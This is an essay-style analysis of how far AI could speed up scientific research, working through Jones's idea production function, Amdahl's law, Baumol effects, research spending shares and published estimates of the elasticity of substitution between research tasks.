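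The same calculation can be done with finite accelerations. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) included survey questions on the plausibility of two maximum accelerations derived from optimistic scenarios, about 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical ones. If we treat these as falls in cost and assume that present spending divides evenly between the two kinds of task, then at σ = 0.5 research would go 44 times as fast with nobody left in the process. If people kept tasks worth 5% of present spending, it would go 27 times as fast. With the same 5% left to people and infinitely good machines for the rest, the limit would be 400 times.

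Automation speeds up research much less if the machines don't improve. If machines took over every human task in Jones's example but were no more cost-effective at those tasks than at their present ones, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25. If the existing machines were barely cheaper than people, full automation would give almost no speedup.

### What a tenfold speedup requires

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold, because the industrial revolution raised the growth rate about 10- to 20-fold. He asks which combinations of automation and machine productivity would achieve this, starting from machines that do half the tasks and take a third of the budget. The table shows how much machine productivity must improve, recalculated from his formula.

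| Human tasks that AI takes over | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | impossible | impossible | 56 times |
| 60% | impossible | 116 times | 20 times |
| 80% | impossible | 11 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 19 times | 6.4 times | 4 times |
| 100% | 6.7 times | 4.4 times | 3 times |

At σ = 0.5, a tenfold speedup is impossible, however productive the machines are, until AI takes over about 53% of the human tasks. The threshold is 30% at σ = 2/3 and 85% as σ approaches 0. Beyond the threshold, automating more of the tasks greatly reduces how productive the machines have to be. An AI developer who wanted a tenfold speedup would therefore do better to build moderately good machines for most of the human tasks than excellent ones for a few.

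Jones applies this to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems working at 10 to 100 times human speed. If σ is 0.5 and more than half of the human research tasks can't be done on a computer, these systems would not produce a tenfold speedup. The result doesn't establish the actual share, which may be close to zero in pure mathematics or software design. Jones thinks a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in those fields. He is much less hopeful about drug development and particle physics, which involve a lot of experimentation.

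A tenfold speedup in one field would have a smaller effect on the whole economy. Goods and services complement one another, as research tasks do, so the areas that improve slowly come to limit overall growth. Jones calls this a double bottleneck.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have used a similar limit for decades. The computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that adding processors to a computer would bring limited gains. Some parts of a program have to run one after another, and extra processors don't help with those. If a fraction *s* of the running time shrinks to nothing and the rest doesn't change, the speedup is

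$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), Amdahl estimated that about 40% of the instructions in real programs were sequential, which would limit the speedup to a factor of 2.5. He thought programmers might halve the sequential part but would probably never cut it to a third of its original size, and he concluded that the maximum speedup was between five and seven. So the first use of the argument already allowed for a shrinking bottleneck, which in research would mean a falling *h*.

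In the invented 12-week project, AI removed seven weeks of work, so the same rule gives a speedup of 12 ÷ 5, or 2.4. Blekhman applies the law to a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Making those steps 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. For commercial aviation, Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI can address 30% of the bottleneck and gets a speedup of about 1.4. He calls the analysis simplistic and allows that some effects may compound, but he rules out a tenfold speedup. Jones's formula also gives a speedup well below ten unless σ is high. If AI is infinitely productive at 30% of the work, the limit is 2.0 at σ = 0.5 and reaches ten only if σ is about 0.85.

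Jones's formula supports him unless σ is high. If AI did 30% of the work instantly, the maximum speedup would be 2.0 times at σ = 0.5, and it would reach ten times only if σ were about 0.85.

Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1.5 at *s* = 1/3, where Jones's gives 2.25 at σ = 0.5. The difference is easy to miss because Jones cites Amdahl's law as an example of a weighted harmonic mean, which is the σ = 0.5 case. The speed of a computer system is a harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts if the effort on each part stays fixed. In the invented laboratory, Amdahl's 1.5 is the step from 1.33 to 2. Jones's 2.25 also includes the gain from moving money from machines to people.

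If the budget can be shifted between tasks, Amdahl's law is instead the limit of Jones's formula as σ approaches 0. A program has to execute every instruction a set number of times, and doing more of one never makes up for doing less of another. But a laboratory with unlimited free analysis might need fewer assays per discovery. At σ = 0.5, the speedup limit for the 12-week project would be 5.8 instead of 2.4. Applying Amdahl's law to a research budget therefore means assuming that no such substitution is possible.

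The law also assumes that a faster computer gets the same job as before. People often use a faster computer to run a bigger simulation, and the sequential part may then be a smaller share of the work. Laboratories could likewise benefit from using AI to attempt larger projects, but only if the human part grows more slowly than the project. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, assumes that a given fraction of the decisions in any task is new to the AI, and that the work of specifying, checking and correcting grows with the size of the task. If so, a project ten times as large needs roughly ten times as much human work, and the human share doesn't shrink.

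### When money cannot hire more people

The 2.25 limit depends on the laboratory being able to spend its savings on more human work at the same wage. Jones takes wages as given because R&D is only about 3% of the economy. This is reasonable for one laboratory hiring a technician, but less convincing when every laboratory in a field wants the same specialists at once, because their wages would rise and the extra money would buy little extra work.

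In the extreme case, the amount of human work doesn't change at all. The invented laboratory then stops at the second row of its table, with a speedup of 1.5. The general limit, which follows from the same production function but isn't in Jones's paper, is

$$(1-s)^{-\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

The exponent is lower by exactly 1. The missing factor, 1/(1 − *s*), is the extra human work that the savings would have bought. As σ approaches 0, so does the new exponent, and in the limit even infinitely good machines give no speedup. For example, if every project needs one approval and the only person who can give it manages one a week, the laboratory finishes one project a week, however good its AI is.

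Automation changes this, because people whose tasks AI takes over may be able to help with the remaining tasks. The next table, also calculated from the model, compares three cases in which people keep a tenth of their tasks and machines do the rest infinitely well.

| σ | Savings can hire more people | Fixed staff who can switch tasks | Fixed staff who cannot switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| close to 0 | 15 | 10 | 1 |
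| 0.3 | 48 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 225 | 150 | 15 |
| 2/3 | 3,375 | 2,250 | 225 |

Being unable to hire costs a factor of 1.5 in every row. Being unable to retrain costs a further factor of 10.

Computing power may also be a fixed input. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the same formula to AI research with unlimited AI researchers and a fixed stock of computing power. With equal weights on the two inputs, the limit on the speedup is 2 at σ = 0.5, 4 at σ = 2/3 and about 32 at σ = 0.83. The note treats any limit below 10 as implausible, because unlimited researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the unpromising ones early. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, not a measurement.

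Forethought also objects that economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of only about two. Predicting the effect of unlimited intelligence from such an estimate requires extrapolating by many orders of magnitude. The objection also applies to Jones's limits. With *s* at one third, doubling machine productivity gives a speedup of between 1.20 and 1.25 for any σ from 0 to 0.8, so a laboratory that had seen only a doubling could hardly tell these values of σ apart. But the limits for the same values range from 1.5 to 7.6.

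## Whether human tasks come to dominate research costs

The speedup limits in the previous section start from a machine cost share *s* of one third, but that share changes as machines improve. Jones derives a formula for the human share, 1 − *s*:

$$\text{human share of spending} = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,C^{-(1-\sigma)}}$$

*C* here is the machines' cost advantage, or how many times as much output a dollar buys from machines as from people. (It is unrelated to the *C* in the growth formulas.)

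With ten equal tasks, nine of them automated, and σ at 0.5, people get 10% of the money when *C* is 1, because every task gets the same amount. When *C* is 100, machine output costs a hundredth as much as human output and the laboratory buys ten times as much of it per task, so it spends a tenth as much on each machine task as on the human one. The nine machine tasks together get 90 cents for each dollar that goes to people, which makes the human share 1 ÷ 1.9, or 53%.

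| Machines' cost advantage (*C*) | Human share of spending | Speedup since *C* was 1 | Further speedup if machines became infinitely good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 53% | 28 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 84 | 1.2 |

The speedups assume that *C* rose because machines got cheaper or better while wages stayed the same. A field can evidently become 84 times as fast while nearly all its spending goes to people, so a high human share is compatible with AI having helped. For a given σ, a high share indicates that little is left to gain from improving the machines at their present tasks.

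The shift is slower when the bottleneck is weaker. At σ = 0.8, people would get 22% of spending at *C* = 100 and 41% at *C* = 10,000. At σ = 1 they would get 10% throughout. Above 1 the effect reverses, because the laboratory buys so much more of the cheaper input that total spending on it rises. Pillai uses an elasticity above 1 between information technology and labour to explain why computer prices and microprocessor performance have improved more slowly over time. In that model, information technology's share of production costs keeps rising. The model concerns production in general, so it doesn't establish what happens in a laboratory, but it is a reason not to assume that the Baumol effect occurs wherever computers get cheaper.

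### When machines take over more tasks

Automation of further tasks pushes the human share down. This table keeps σ at 0.5.

| Automated share of tasks (β) | Human share at *C* = 1 | Human share at *C* = 100 | Human share at *C* = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

Cutting the human tasks to a tenth roughly cancels a hundredfold rise in the machines' cost advantage. More generally, the human share stays constant if the ratio of automated to human tasks grows (1 − σ) times as fast as *C*. If *C* doubled every year, that ratio would have to rise by about 41% a year at σ = 0.5. This kind of balance explains why capital's share of income levelled off in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues.

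The human share of costs can also collapse without research getting any faster. Suppose people do one task in ten and take 92% of the budget, and a new machine can do their task for almost exactly what they cost. The laboratory switches to the machine and the human share falls to zero, but a unit of research costs about the same as before. The machine now takes 92% of the budget and is as much of a bottleneck as the people were. Measuring the progress of AI by the fall in labour costs would therefore greatly overstate it.

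The human share of the budget never falls below 1 − β, the share of tasks people do, because a laboratory uses machines only where they are at least as cost-effective as people. Spending data can therefore show the minimum share of tasks that machines do, but not the maximum. If two thirds of the budget goes to people, machines must be doing at least a third of the tasks, but they could be doing 99 percent of them.

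### Computing in the 1970s

Computing is a historical precedent. In *Unbalanced Growth Revisited*, Baumol, Blackman and Wolff (1985) studied activities that combine an input whose productivity grows fast with one whose productivity hardly grows. Such an activity gets cheaper quickly at first, because most of its budget goes on the improving input. As that input shrinks to a small part of the budget, the activity's cost starts to behave like the cost of the stagnant input, a pattern they called asymptotic stagnancy.

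One example is a computing department, which needs hardware and also people to write software and maintain the machines. Baumol's 1985 paper *Information Technology and the Service Sector* cites estimates that labour's share of computing budgets rose from perhaps 20% to about 80% over the 1970s. He expected computing budgets to become much like those of violin playing or private tutoring, where labour is most of the cost.

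These numbers allow a rough check on σ. Spending on labour for each dollar of hardware rose from 25 cents to $4, or 16-fold. If people and machines kept the same tasks, the hardware's cost advantage must have risen 16-fold for σ close to 0, 256-fold for σ = 0.5 and about a million-fold for σ = 0.8. Moore's law, usually stated as a doubling every two years, gives a factor of 32 in a decade, which would put σ at about 0.2. That would indicate a strong bottleneck if the list of tasks didn't change, but it probably did, because organisations were also writing programs for jobs that nobody had computerised before. New human tasks raise the human share at any σ, so part of the 16-fold rise may have come from them.

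Baumol counted software production among the activities that depend partly on handicraft labour, and he made his forecast conditional on that labour being nearly irreducible, or at least hard to reduce. The condition held long enough to transform computing budgets, but it is weakening now that AI systems write code.

Baumol put certain types of research in the same group as software and teaching. Baumol and Wolff (1983), in *Feedback from productivity growth to R & D*, had already examined the link between research and productivity elsewhere in the economy. In Baumol's account, research raises productivity in manufacturing and other industries, which makes labour-dependent activities relatively more expensive. Research is partly one of those activities, so its success raises its own relative price. Firms then buy less research than they otherwise would, and productivity grows more slowly.

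When *C* rises, research can therefore get cheaper or more expensive, depending on the cause. In the laboratory at *C* = 100, people do a tenth of the tasks and account for 53% of spending. If machines become twice as productive, *C* rises to 200, the human share of spending rises to 61%, and a unit of research gets 26% cheaper. If researchers' wages double instead, *C* and the human share rise by the same amounts, but a unit of research gets 48% more expensive.

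Baumol thought the feedback might make productivity growth oscillate, and pointed to the frequent swings in US productivity growth between 1884 and 1969. Many other things could have caused those swings. His warning against generalising from short periods is more persuasive. He admits that long data series had contradicted claims he had published, and mentions cases in which some variable declined for thirty years and then suddenly stopped declining. The same caution applies to generalising from one decade of computing budgets.

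### What research budgets look like now

The US source that Jones cites for his two-thirds labour share is an official survey of companies, so the share could be quite different in university laboratories. The remaining third also covers more than machines. If half of it went on buildings and materials, people would receive 80% of the money spent on people and machines, and the smallest possible automated share would fall from a third to a fifth.

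Most research spending already goes on people. That alone doesn't establish a Baumol effect, which is a rise in their share of spending over time. A field that had barely mechanised would also spend most of its money on people.

The economist Bronwyn Hall (2025) discusses these expenditure shares in a comment on Jones's paper, using particle physics as a test case. In Jones's summary, computers radically improved some key tasks in that field, yet people still do a high share of the important ones. One reason is that new tools create new tasks for people. For example, a detector that records far more collisions leaves physicists with more decisions about which to keep and how to rule out equipment errors.

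The formula can accommodate this by adding a new human task to the list. In the laboratory with nine automated tasks and one human task, at *C* = 100 and σ = 0.5, a second human task would raise the human share from 53% to 69%, even though the machines still do the same nine tasks just as well. The laboratory may also be answering questions that it couldn't have asked before, in which case a comparison of the cost of a unit of research before and after isn't very meaningful.

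Hall's example is a useful caution against forecasts that list today's human tasks and subtract each one as AI learns to do it. But the example covers only one field, and particle physics relies unusually heavily on enormous custom-built instruments. It also comes mostly from a period when computers could calculate but couldn't make the new decisions that their calculations created. It is harder to say whether AI will be able to make those decisions.

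### AI laboratories

Companies that develop AI may instead spend more on computing than on staff. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how far AI can speed up AI research, and ask companies for the data that would most help answer that question. Among the biggest unknowns, they list how R&D spending is divided between people, data, computing for experiments and computing for running AI models.

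A total for computing wouldn't be enough, because laboratories use computing both to run AI models that help with research and to run experiments. An AI laboratory with a budget of $1 billion might spend $250 million on staff, $150 million on running AI models, and $600 million on computing for experiments. If everything except staff counts as machine work, *s* is 75%, and with σ at 0.5 the formula for infinitely good machines gives a maximum speedup of 16. But a smarter AI model doesn't make the chips for experiments free. If only the work that now costs $150 million became free and unlimited, the maximum would be 1.4. If AI also took over everything the staff do, at no cost, the maximum would be 2.8.

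A low human share in such a company is therefore weak evidence that research can speed up without limit, because experiments could be the bottleneck instead. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies often devote a large part of their computing to experiments, and that this will hold research back if experiments and AI capabilities are strong complements. They list human labour and data as other possible bottlenecks.

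Prices also complicate the comparison. At any σ below 1, the human share of costs rises when companies competing for the same few researchers bid up their pay, and falls when they bid up the price of chips. Two companies that did identical research could also report different splits, depending on how they account for pay in shares and whether they spread the cost of chips over several years.

People may also keep tasks that AI could do equally well. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between research that AI can do at equal cost and research that people have actually stopped doing, and they cite slow diffusion and regulation as reasons for a gap between the two. Salaries for work in that gap would count as spending on human tasks, even though AI could do the work.

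### What a change in the human share reveals

If machines are improving and the human share of research costs rises, the simplest explanation is a Baumol bottleneck, in which σ is below 1 and automation isn't spreading fast enough to offset the effect. New human tasks or higher wages could also contribute. A falling human share is harder to interpret, because machines may be taking over more tasks, σ may be above 1, or machines may have become more expensive relative to people.

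Even the size of a change in the human share of spending doesn't identify its cause. In each of the three hypothetical fields in the next table, machines start out doing half of the tasks and people account for 67% of spending. Some years later, the human share is about 73%.

| What happened | σ | Machines' cost advantage (*C*) | Automated share (β) | Speedup so far | Further speedup if machines became infinitely good |
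| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines became four times as cost-effective, and the bottleneck is weak | 0.8 | 32, then 128 | 50% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Machines stayed expensive and became only 1.75 times as cost-effective | 0.5 | 4, then 7 | 50% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Machines became four times as cost-effective and took over more tasks | 0.5 | 4, then 16 | 50%, then 60% | 1.9 | 1.9 |

These fields can't be told apart by their spending alone. Yet research has sped up much more in the field where automation is spreading than in the one with expensive machines, and the field with the weak bottleneck would gain by far the most from better machines.

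The level of the human share is no more informative. The two-thirds figure fits a field in which machines do a third of the tasks and are no more cost-effective than people. At σ = 0.5, it also fits a field in which machines do nine tenths of the tasks and are 324 times as cost-effective as people. If machines took over all the remaining human tasks and did them as cost-effectively as their present ones, research wouldn't speed up at all in the first field but would go 7.3 times as fast in the second.

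The missing information is what each task costs when a machine does it and when a person does it. Jones proposes measuring this directly, for example by comparing correct solutions per dollar for an AI system and for people. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the share of technical advances at AI companies that AI produces, which would give some indication of β. With *C* and β known, spending figures could be used to estimate σ. If machines did 90% of the tasks in a field and were 100 times as cost-effective as people, a human share of spending of 53% would imply that σ is 0.5, while a share of 22% would imply 0.8. This inference assumes that the laboratory moves money freely to wherever it does the most good. If a grant fixes the number of staff in advance, σ can't be inferred from the human share in this way.

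## How strongly research steps limit one another

Economists can estimate σ from spending figures only if they already know which tasks machines do and at what cost. Another way is to change one input and measure how the output changes. Economists have tried this with people who write scientific papers and with the staff and computers of AI companies. In both cases, the project's tasks were not divided between people and AI systems, so applying the results to AI takes extra assumptions. The term "weak link" also causes some confusion because people use it for three rules that imply different amounts of harm from one bad step.

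### Three versions of the weakest link

Under the minimum rule, total output equals the output of the worst step, so improving any other step doesn't raise total output. The idea production function becomes this rule in the limit as σ approaches 0.

In Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993, success probabilities multiply. If step *i* works with probability *q*ᵢ, and a project is worth *B* when all *n* steps work, its expected value is

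$$B \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

A project with ten steps that each work 99% of the time has a success rate of 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. If one step drops to 50%, the project's success rate falls to 45.7%.

The third version is the bracket in the idea production function with σ below 1. Economists call it a CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". Charles Jones used one in 2011 to explain how problems at a few points in a production chain can keep a whole country poor. Jones and Tonetti add up the tasks instead of averaging them, so total output can never exceed the output of the scarcest task. At σ = 0.5, two tasks with an output of 1 each give a total of ½, and making one unlimited raises the total to 1, the same doubling as in the earlier example of analysis and assays.

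| Rule | All ten steps at 99% | One step at 50% | Two steps at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| O-ring | 90.4% | 45.7% | 23.1% |
| CES with σ = 0.5 | 99% | 90.2% | 82.8% |

One bad step roughly halves the result under the first two rules but reduces it by only 9% under the third. A second bad step does not reduce the result further under the minimum rule, but halves it again in the O-ring model.

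Strictly speaking, the O-ring model has an elasticity of substitution of 1, because it multiplies its inputs, as a CES function does at σ = 1 after raising each input to an exponent. An O-ring project has a ceiling only because no step can work more than 100% of the time. If one step works 50% of the time, perfecting the other nine raises the project's success rate from 45.7% to 50%.

Jones proposes judging σ in a field by asking whether failure at one critical step can ruin the whole project, as it clearly can in designing a rocket or a building. But this test shows only that σ is 1 or less. It can't distinguish 1 from 0.5, and in the two-task example there is no ceiling when σ is 1 but a ceiling of 2 when σ is 0.5.

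The harm also depends on when people notice a failure. Suppose nine steps work 99% of the time, one works half the time, and a failed step can be repeated. If people notice each failure at once, the average project takes 11.1 attempts at individual steps, about 10% more than the 10.1 needed if every step is 99% reliable. If failures show up only at the end, the whole sequence has to start again, and the unreliable step roughly doubles the work per success, from 11.1 steps if every step is 99% reliable to 21.9. Jones expects researchers to add verification tasks where mistakes do serious harm, and notes that people would need to do less checking if AI could check its own output.

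### Co-authors

Jones's calculations use a σ of 0.5, which is close to an estimate that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor published in 2019. They gave each scientist and inventor a citation-based index that took every co-author into account, then estimated how team members' indices combine to predict the citations of their joint work. Jones reports that they analysed hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately, and that σ appeared to be below 1 in all of them, with a median of about 0.5.

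At σ = 0.5, the team's average is the harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to low values. Suppose one author has an index of 10 and the other 90. The ordinary average is 50, but the harmonic mean is 18. Adding ten points to the weaker author's index raises the harmonic mean to 32.7, while adding them to the stronger author's raises it only to 18.2. If the weaker author's index stays at 10, the harmonic mean stays below 20 however high the other author's index rises.

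*Watch out for the weakies!* (2019), a Marginal Revolution blog post on the paper, describes this as the O-ring model in scientific research. A CES function with σ below 1 fits the result better than the literal O-ring model, in which the two indices would multiply and doubling either would have the same effect. With the harmonic mean, doubling the weaker author's index raises the team's by 82%, and doubling the stronger author's raises it by 5%.

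Kremer's model correctly predicts that good researchers work with other good researchers. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that teams tend to form among people with similar citation impact in every field of science and patenting. If two authors have a citation impact of 10 and two have 90, pairing like with like gives harmonic means of 10 and 90, or 100 in total, while two mixed pairs give 36, so there is a lot to gain from sorting. But similar people also meet in the same departments and at the same conferences, so they would write papers together even if sorting gained them nothing.

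Sorting also makes σ harder to estimate. Two authors who each have an index of 50 average 50 under every rule, so only mixed teams provide information about σ, and mixed teams may be unusual. A famous professor who writes a paper with a first-year student may have picked a modest project for the student to learn on. The paper would then get few citations because of the project, but this would look like an effect of the student's low index. The index predicted the success of papers and patents outside the original sample better than existing measures did, but that doesn't rule out project choice as an explanation.

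Applying the results for co-authors to machines is a larger leap. Jones says in a footnote that the study varies people, not machines, but that the same analytic principles apply. One difference is that a stronger author can take over whatever the weaker one does badly. The weaker author then matters less, so σ between tasks could be even lower than σ between people. The data also cover a narrow range, as in Forethought's objection to economists' estimates of σ, because no co-author can produce a million analyses overnight for almost nothing.

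### Researchers and computing

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily researchers and computing power replace each other in AI research. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on prices. If a company keeps its costs as low as possible, then

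$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{research computing}}{\text{staff}}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of computing}}\right) + \text{constant}$$

If the price of computing halves relative to wages, a company with σ = 0.5 buys 1.4 times as much computing per employee, and one with σ = 2 buys four times as much. The companies responded even more strongly, with an estimated σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make researchers and computing good substitutes.

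Whitfill and Wu then changed the definition of the second input. An idea that works on a small AI model may fail on a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the scale of the largest models. They counted how many such experiments a company could run by dividing its research computing by the computing used to train its models. With this definition, they estimated σ at −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, a value that would mean researchers can't make up for missing experiments at all.

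The reversal comes from how the price of computing is measured. Suppose a unit of computing falls to a tenth of its old price while the largest training run grows a thousandfold. An experiment at full scale then costs a hundred times more. If price is measured per unit, a company that spends a growing share of its budget on computing is buying more because computing got cheaper, but if price is measured per full-scale experiment, the company is paying more for something it can't do without.

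| Data used | σ with research computing | σ with near-frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in all the variations they tried, but the estimate of σ in that row is 0.89, and a value below 1 means that researchers and computing are complements. The standard error is 0.10, so the true value could easily be 1 or slightly more. The difference between 0.89 and 1 matters less than it seems, because at σ = 0.89 and equal weights, unlimited researchers with a fixed stock of computing could still speed up research about 270-fold.

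It is hard to choose between the two columns. The first rests on better data, but Whitfill and Wu point out that accounting for the size of training runs completely changes its estimate, which shouldn't happen if the column described research correctly.

The second column has a more basic problem, because the authors had no direct figures for research computing. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is the same ratio times a constant, so by assumption it never changes. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio does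 not distort the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both columns are unreliable.

In that later paper, Whitfill, Wu and their co-authors call the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams random amounts of staff and computing or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both. I expect asking managers to work poorly for small changes.

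With equal weights on the two inputs, doubling the number of researchers would increase progress by 33% at σ = 0.5 and by 47% at σ = 2.58. Few managers can guess precisely enough to distinguish the two. Asking them about a tenfold increase would be more useful, because it would multiply progress by 1.8 at the lower σ and by 4.6 at the higher one.

### People and AI systems

Even a perfect version of this study would not estimate the σ that matters for human tasks, which describes whether more machine work on some tasks can make up for less human work on others. The computing in the study ran training and experiments, and Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the researchers' own work before 2025. Their σ therefore describes whether more thinking can replace experiments.

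Tadepalli (2026) writes of the second quantity in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*: "No estimate of σ exists." He lists values from 0.5 to 0.67 that other models of AI and growth assume, based on studies of capital and labour in the wider economy. Jones and Tonetti cite a similar 2025 estimate by the economist Alwyn Young, who found 0.4 to 0.5. They explain that such estimates don't quite measure σ, because when machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on the tasks machines already do and also give them new tasks. If an estimate includes both responses, σ between tasks must be lower than the estimate. That would suggest a fairly strong bottleneck if research resembles the rest of the economy, which nobody has shown.

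For some questions, not knowing σ precisely matters little. Tadepalli asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips. In his simulations, learning σ exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about the answer. σ affects only one of his two conditions, which concerns how fast AI takes over tasks, and at his central values that condition holds even if σ is 0. This result depends on AI continuing to take over tasks quickly. In a laboratory where people keep the same tasks, σ still largely determines how much AI can speed up research.

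### Breakthroughs in single tasks

Without direct estimates, one can look at history. Jones asks whether progress in a field explodes when researchers become vastly better at one important task. Inverting one matrix for a large regression would take him a lifetime by hand, he says, and takes his computer a minute, but economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. Telescopes, microscopes and spectrometers are also vastly better than human senses. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, greatly improved one part of drug design without speeding up the rest very much. Jones concludes that σ is low, probably near 0.5.

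One reply is that these tasks may have been a small part of the cost of research to begin with. In that case even a very large improvement would have saved little, whatever the value of σ. The table shows how much this share matters, using Jones's own formula to calculate the speedup of a whole field when one task becomes a million times as productive.

| The task's share of spending beforehand | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
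| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 121 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | about 10,000 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 63 | about 90,000 |

If the task took 1% of spending, we could hardly tell from the field's history whether σ was 0 or 1. At 30%, the difference would be obvious. A σ of 1.5 looks implausible in every row, because no one claims that computers made economics a hundred times as fast. So the argument is good evidence against research tasks being easy substitutes, but much weaker evidence for a σ of 0.5.

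Matrix inversion is also an awkward example because economists had substitutes for large regressions. Before computers, they used smaller samples and simpler methods, or relied on theory. If large regressions had been an essential task with σ below 1, the Baumol effect would have led them to spend nearly all their time on arithmetic. A fixed list of tasks therefore describes what happened rather poorly.

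The right comparison for a field is also unclear. Astronomy has no agreed unit of progress, and astronomers without telescopes would presumably have run out of discoveries long ago. When φ is below 1, a field may need steadily better instruments just to keep making discoveries at the same rate, so instruments may have helped enormously even if that rate stayed constant.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the country's productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. This agrees with Jones's reading of the history of science, but it isn't independent evidence for a low σ, because they assumed a low σ to calculate it. They also relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks businesses automated in which year, a step they call heroic.

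### Strong links between projects

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni took the opposite view in a 2023 essay, *Science Is a Strong-Link Problem*. Food safety is a weak-link problem, because one contaminated product can poison people even if all the others are safe. Music is a strong-link problem, because listeners can ignore the bad songs. Mastroianni argues that science is also a strong-link problem, because a field advances through its best work. He thinks efforts to keep out bad research do harm if they also keep out strange ideas that might turn out to be right.

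As a formula, the strong-link rule would set a field's progress equal to the maximum of its results, whereas the strictest weak-link rule takes the minimum. No positive σ produces a maximum. Even if σ is infinite, results add up, so a hundred mediocre papers could equal one great one, which is impossible under the strong-link rule.

This doesn't contradict the evidence from co-authors, which concerns people working on a single paper. A careless assay can ruin one project without affecting others. A field can also choose between projects, which makes it more flexible than any one of them. Suppose one kind of project needs four assays and one analysis, and another needs one assay and four analyses. Neither allows any substitution, and each yields one discovery. With 100 assays and 100 analyses, a field can complete 20 projects of each kind and make 40 discoveries. If analysis becomes unlimited,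 the field can switch entirely to the second kind and make 100. A field with only the first kind would make 25 discoveries either way. So a σ estimated within projects can understate how much a whole field gains from AI, although the 100 assays still set a limit.

Research stops being a strong-link problem, in which progress depends on the best work, when projects depend on one another. If a new study builds on five earlier findings, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 33%. Researchers can ignore bad papers if they can recognise them before building on them.

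With that proviso, cheap AI attempts could achieve a great deal. A ten-step project in which each step works 80% of the time succeeds only 11% of the time, but 27 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. If AI does every step for $10 an attempt, the 27 attempts cost $270. If each attempt also includes a $4,000 assay, they cost about $108,000. The attempts also have to fail for different reasons. If an AI model gets three problems in ten wrong in the same way every time, repeated attempts will never solve more than 70% of the problems.

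Someone also has to find the success among the failures. Suppose AI proposes 10,000 ideas whose values follow a bell curve, and a field can test ten. The benefit depends on how well the AI ranks its ideas, measured here by the correlation between its scores and the ideas' true values.

| Correlation | Best idea among the ten tested, in standard deviations above average | Random tests needed to do as well |
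| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | about 40 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | about 500 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 10,000 |

If a field can test only ten of 10,000 ideas, even a poor ranking makes those ten tests as useful as about forty tests of ideas picked at random. With no ability to rank, the other 9,990 ideas add nothing, and an AI system that proposed ten times as many ideas would not help the field.

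## Judgment and the choice of research goals

What researchers call judgment includes ranking untested ideas, choosing a problem, interpreting ambiguous results and deciding what a result is worth. An AI system may be good at one of these and bad at another, and sometimes the obstacle is something other than ability. The Robin project, which found a glaucoma drug that might treat a form of blindness, has an example of each.

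| Kind of judgment | Example from the Robin project | Who had to do it | Main obstacle to handing it to AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a problem | Working on dry macular degeneration | People | Partly ability, partly that the goal belongs to people |
| Predicting which approach will work | Picking a treatment strategy and ranking drugs | Robin | Ability |
| Interpreting ambiguous results | Deciding between a 7.5-fold and a 1.75-fold effect | People | Ability |
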